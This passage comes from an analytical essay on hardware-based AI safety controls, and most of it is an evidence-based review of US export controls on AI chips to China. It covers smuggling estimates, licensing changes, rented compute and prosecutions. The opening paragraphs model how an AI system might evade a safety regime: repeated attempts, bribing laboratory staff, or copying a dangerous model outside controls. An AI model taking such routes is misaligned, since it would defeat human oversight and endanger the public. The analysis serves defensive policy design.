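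Punishment would do little to discourage evasion by an AI system, because a court can imprison only a person who directs the system, and only if the police can find that person. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want compliance to rest on hardware that makes violations physically impossible rather than on fear of legal sanctions.

The attempts may be less effective than their number suggests. Copies of one system are likely to share the same blind spots, so a defence that stops one may stop nearly all of them. Failed attempts can also raise the alarm. Suppose attempts come one after another, each has a probability p of succeeding and a probability d of exposing the attacker, and exposure allows the defenders to stop the rest. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

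p / (p + d)

If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding (p) and a 1 per cent chance of being detected and stopping the attacker (d), the attacker's overall chance of success is at most 33 per cent, however many attempts they make. If d is 10 per cent, the limit is about 5 per cent. This protection depends on the defenders reacting between attempts, and it disappears if the attacker can launch thousands before anyone responds.

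Physical stages limit the number of attempts more reliably, because an AI system can copy its own software but not a laboratory. In the virus example, a system that always passed the checks on design and computing would still have to get through synthesis and dispersal. If each of those stages stopped 90 per cent of attempts, 1 per cent would succeed. The system might improve its odds by persuading or bribing laboratory staff. If the harm happens entirely in software, as when a system copies a dangerous model to computers outside the regime, there may be no physical stage to stop it.

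## Evidence from export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are the broadest restriction on AI hardware so far, but they have always had gaps. Chinese companies have obtained computing power through smuggled chips, data centres abroad, weaker chips that the rules allowed, and chips made in China.

The controls are only a partial test of a hardware safety regime, because they restrict who may own a chip and not what the chip will run. A smuggled chip works normally once it reaches a Chinese data centre. If it also needed a current licence to operate, as in the CNAS design, its new owner would face a second obstacle. The record since 2022 is therefore evidence of how easily chips change hands, but not of how hard it would be to defeat controls inside them.

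The evaders of these controls are also better placed than most evaders. Some of the buyers are companies with very large budgets, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China. A criminal group hiding from its own government would find the same routes harder to use. Washington also did not try to close every route. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes a policy of keeping China from obtaining or making alternatives to advanced chips while American firms kept selling it less advanced ones.

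### How the rules changed

- October 2022: The Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of certain advanced chips, chip-making equipment and supercomputer products, according to Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025).
- October 2023: The department tightened the limits and widened their scope. Nvidia developed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them.
- December 2024: The department added high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.
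- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Solar Daily describes as a cap on most countries' imports of advanced chips. The Trump administration abandoned it in May, before it took effect.
- April 2025: Washington required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales.
- July 2025: Nvidia said the government would license the H20 again, but Beijing soon reportedly barred Chinese firms from buying it, according to Energy Daily.
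- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, as Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) records. A rule of January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.
- November 2026: The department restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad, and required licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

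Few of these rules went unchanged long enough to show their full effect. Chinese companies could also keep using chips they had lawfully imported before each change, although the November 2026 rule covers chips already installed in data centres abroad.

### How much smugglers have moved

IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study, found that smuggling was already happening on a small scale and might grow. In June 2025, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* estimated that smugglers had moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, although the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

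CNAS used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a value for each unknown, such as the number of companies involved and the size of their orders, and records the range of totals. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS warns that sellers' figures are patchy and probably unreliable.

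Epoch AI extended the count to the end of 2025. It measures chips in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that calculates twice as fast as Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two approaches. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted, or that a company can't account for, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and shipments that never reached China, then raises it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, giving a median of 530,000. The second approach multiplies the estimated number of sellers in the Chinese market (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handles, giving a median of 700,000.

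The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling remains hidden. Epoch AI's central estimate assumes that investigators have found a quarter of all smuggling, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If investigators have found 200,000 H100-equivalents of real smuggling, the total would be 250,000 at the highest detection rate and 2 million at the lowest.

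Two cases also account for about nine-tenths of the alleged diversion. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Super Micro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, though the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, and nobody has established where the rest went.

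Epoch AI's figure is close to an earlier one of 452,000 H100-equivalents from ChinaTalk, a publication that covers Chinese technology. The two estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI modelled the resale market largely on CNAS's work. If CNAS misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction.

The table shows what Epoch AI's range would mean if China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and its own factories, and the world had about 22 million. Both figures are approximate because they are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

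| Smuggled by the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents | Share of China's computing power | Increase over what China had without smuggling | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 19% | 24% | 7% |
| 660,000 | 35% | 55% | 8% |
| 1.6 million | 57% | 133% | 13% |

Smuggling was therefore very important to China but small compared with the world total. The median estimate is roughly what a single American developer, xAI, had at the time.

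Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but their total computing power tripled, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had switched to newer models. Trade through a route that was still open grew as the authorities closed others, as happened with drugs, although Chinese demand for AI chips was rising anyway.

### The weaker chips that China could buy

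Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export controls. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when the US began requiring a licence to export it. Those chips had the combined computing speed of about 220,000 H100s.

The sudden end of those sales gives a rough measure of displacement. If China imported the H20s evenly over about a year, it received some 55,000 H100-equivalents a quarter. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that these chips equaled about 44,000 H100s. Smuggling in those months was enough to replace about four-fifths of the lost supply. Some of it would have happened anyway, because the trade was already well established. But demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington lifted the restriction in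 July, which suggests that at least part of the increase in smuggling was displacement.

On the same figures, Chinese buyers paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent of raw computing speed for the H20, the chip they were allowed to buy, and about $23,000 for smuggled chips, even though the smuggled chips were more expensive than the same chips sold lawfully elsewhere. This comparison understates the H20's usefulness, because it is better suited to running finished models than to training them. CNAS's median estimates reflect this difference, with smuggled chips making up 10 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024 but only 6 per cent of the capacity for running models.

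Even so, the companies that spent $18 billion on H20s can't all have been buying whatever was cheapest. C* includes risk as well as money, and a large company may pay a lot to avoid prosecution or a broken supply contract. Smugglers may also have had too few chips to sell, in which case their limited supply protected the regime, as the scarcity of old chips did in the earlier example.

H200 sales could have become a much larger permitted route into China. House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. The chips were H200s and a comparable AMD model, and the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so delivering all the approved chips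 would have increased China's computing power by nearly half.

Most of the approved chips seem not to have arrived. The licence records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May 2026 about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but had received none, and that a Commerce official described shipments in July as very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to a company statement to Reuters quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*.

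A working legal route might have undercut the smugglers. The US government planned to take 25 per cent of H200 sales, which would have added less to the price than smugglers usually add. Buyers who wanted Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would still have had to use the black market.

### Rented computing power

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could lawfully rent access to chips they were not allowed to import. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that a company providing computing capacity was not shipping anything to its customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) mentions data centres in Southeast Asia as one source of this capacity.

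Epoch AI's totals exclude rented computing, so they understate what Chinese developers could use. If, hypothetically, Chinese companies had also rented 500,000 H100-equivalents abroad, they would have had 27 per cent more computing power at the end of 2025 than the median estimate. Even an accurate count of smuggled chips would leave out rented computing, so it can't show how well the controls limited access.

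The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that will give a "significant volume" of computing power to companies owned in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That volume is equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip ran at 40 per cent of a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, 750 of them would need almost 13 months to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The rule therefore restricts frontier training much more than small projects.

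Renting should be easier to police than smuggling, because the chips stay in a building whose owner will probably want to buy more of them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier must treat it as a warning sign if a data centre doesn't provide enough information about its customers. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and gives data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold 90 days to obtain a licence, so the deadline falls in February 2027 and there are no results to judge yet. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill giving it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a change in the law.

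### Chips made in China

American export rules have much less influence over chips that China makes itself. US officials estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, and observers generally compare its best chip with the H100. If so, Huawei added less than half as much computing power that year as smugglers did, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling. Chinese production may have grown since.

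Developers also seem to have preferred foreign chips. CNAS examined 22 notable AI models that Chinese organisations had developed on their own by 2025 and whose training hardware was publicly known. Only two were trained on Chinese chips. The sample may be unrepresentative, since a developer who used smuggled chips would have good reason not to name them.

Part of this domestic supply also came from abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made some of Huawei's AI chips, and CNAS reports that TSMC came under investigation for this. The November 2026 rule gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an order from a Chinese designer needs no licence. This may have a more lasting effect than action against dealers, because factories are much harder to replace.

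### Prices and delays

If the cost-raising view is right, Chinese buyers should be paying more or waiting longer for chips. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In one case, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, and in another, servers worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of only 28 per cent.

At a premium of 50 to 100 per cent, a fixed budget buys between half and two-thirds as many chips. The effect on a whole project is smaller, because developers also pay for buildings, electricity and staff. If chips account for half the cost of a data centre, doubling their price raises the total by 50 per cent. A large company or a government could afford that increase, though it could ruin a start-up.

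Some evidence points the other way. CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times article reporting that Nvidia's AI chips cost less to rent in China than in the United States. Several Chinese resellers and start-ups also told journalists that controlled chips were easy to obtain. But resellers have an interest in advertising their supply, and a start-up may need only a few hundred chips. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000. These accounts show that small buyers could find chips, but not that anyone could assemble the 100,000 or so that some frontier developers use.

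Delays are easiest to see in permitted sales. Companies were still waiting for their first H200s five months after the president announced that China could buy them.

### Prosecutions

Governments have brought a series of large cases. Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over servers worth $390 million. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had broken up the network. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro, who pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. Taiwan indicted nine people in September over exports of the more recent B300 chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

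In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small computer company in California. The Los Angeles Times article *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) says prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. One order, for 27 servers with H100 chips, cost about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 a chip at the usual eight chips a server. At the same price, the network broken up in December 2025 would have moved about 4,600 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

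CNAS calculates that the smugglers in just three reported cases probably made more than double what the Bureau of Industry and Security spends on export enforcement in a year, and the smuggling trade kept growing through 2025. Nvidia said the Lui case showed that smuggling was "a losing proposition", according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, but that may be true only for the people arrested.

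The cases also show that detection usually comes late. Lui's alleged conduct took place in 2023 and 2024, so buyers would have had any chips he sent for about two years before his arrest. Epoch AI observes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier shipments. A prosecution may deter other smugglers, but it can't recover or disable chips already in China. Location verification could speed up detection.

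Inspections alone have not been enough to prevent smuggling. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, one order for 2,400 H100s was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts those chips as smuggled to China.

### The case that the controls have failed

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, both because of smuggling and because more efficient methods let developers do more with the chips they have. Its main example of such efficiency is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 for anyone to download. DeepSeek said that R1 rivalled the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. Chatham House attributes this to better use of memory and artificially generated training data rather than access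 to the best chips.

DeepSeek's success is strong evidence that the controls did not keep China from producing a highly capable model. If their purpose was to keep a particular level of capability from China, or from everyone, they failed as soon as R1 was available to download. DeepSeek's success is much weaker evidence that the controls had no effect, because the company might have released a better model, or released it sooner, with more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

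More efficient methods are also available to developers with plenty of chips. If a new technique cuts the computing power needed to train a model to a third, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival can still train ten times as many such models. Efficiency makes the controls less able to keep a developer from reaching a given dangerous capability, but it doesn't by itself remove the advantage of having more computing power. That advantage will matter less if extra computing power brings diminishing improvements, or if success depends more on putting AI to use across the economy, as Chatham House expects.

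Critics also say the controls helped China's chip industry. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, warned in September 2025 that American restrictions and Beijing's policies would together fuel the industry's growth, and said Chinese firms were "nanoseconds behind us". Nvidia wanted to sell to China, so Huang had an interest in making this argument. China was already trying to build its own chip industry before 2022, so it is hard to tell how much of the later growth the controls caused. Customers who pay a premium for smuggled Nvidia chips evidently either consider Chinese chips worse or can't get enough Chinese chips.

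Gomes cites the chip controls as evidence that restrictions push activity out of the authorities' sight. The H20 episode gives his argument some support, but he does not show that the authorities would have seen more without the controls. Before October 2022, as Epoch AI notes, the controls applied to chip-making equipment or to particular companies, such as Huawei, so the authorities would have learned little from licence applications about other Chinese buyers of AI chips.

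### The case that the controls have worked

Defenders of the controls point to the difference in total computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China had about 8 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the top of its range is about 13 per cent. The figures Gomes quotes are for large computer clusters rather than total computing power, but they also put China far behind the United States, even though Chinese companies had several routes that the controls did not cover.

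A large gap would probably exist even without the controls, because American companies have invested so heavily in data centres. The controls account only for the part of the gap that Chinese companies would otherwise have closed. Measuring that part requires an estimate of how many chips those companies would have bought in an open market. The studies by CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI do not include one, because they count only the chips that reached China.

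The licence applications are the best available indication of that demand. Companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips within about six months, with about 1.8 times the total computing power China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If the requests were genuine, the controls had been blocking a great deal of demand that no other route could meet.

The number may overstate demand. Applicants who expect the government to approve only part of a request may ask for more than they need, and the requests include a backlog that built up over three years of restrictions, so they don't reflect a normal rate of purchase. But even if only a third of the requests reflected real orders, those orders would still have increased China's computing power by about 60 per cent.

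China's own policy also complicates the comparison. The Chinese government reportedly told companies not to buy the H20 after the US government had agreed to allow sales, and it might have limited imports in some years even without US controls. Some of China's chip shortage since mid-2025 is therefore probably the Chinese government's choice, made partly to protect the domestic chip industry that US restrictions had given it more reason to build.
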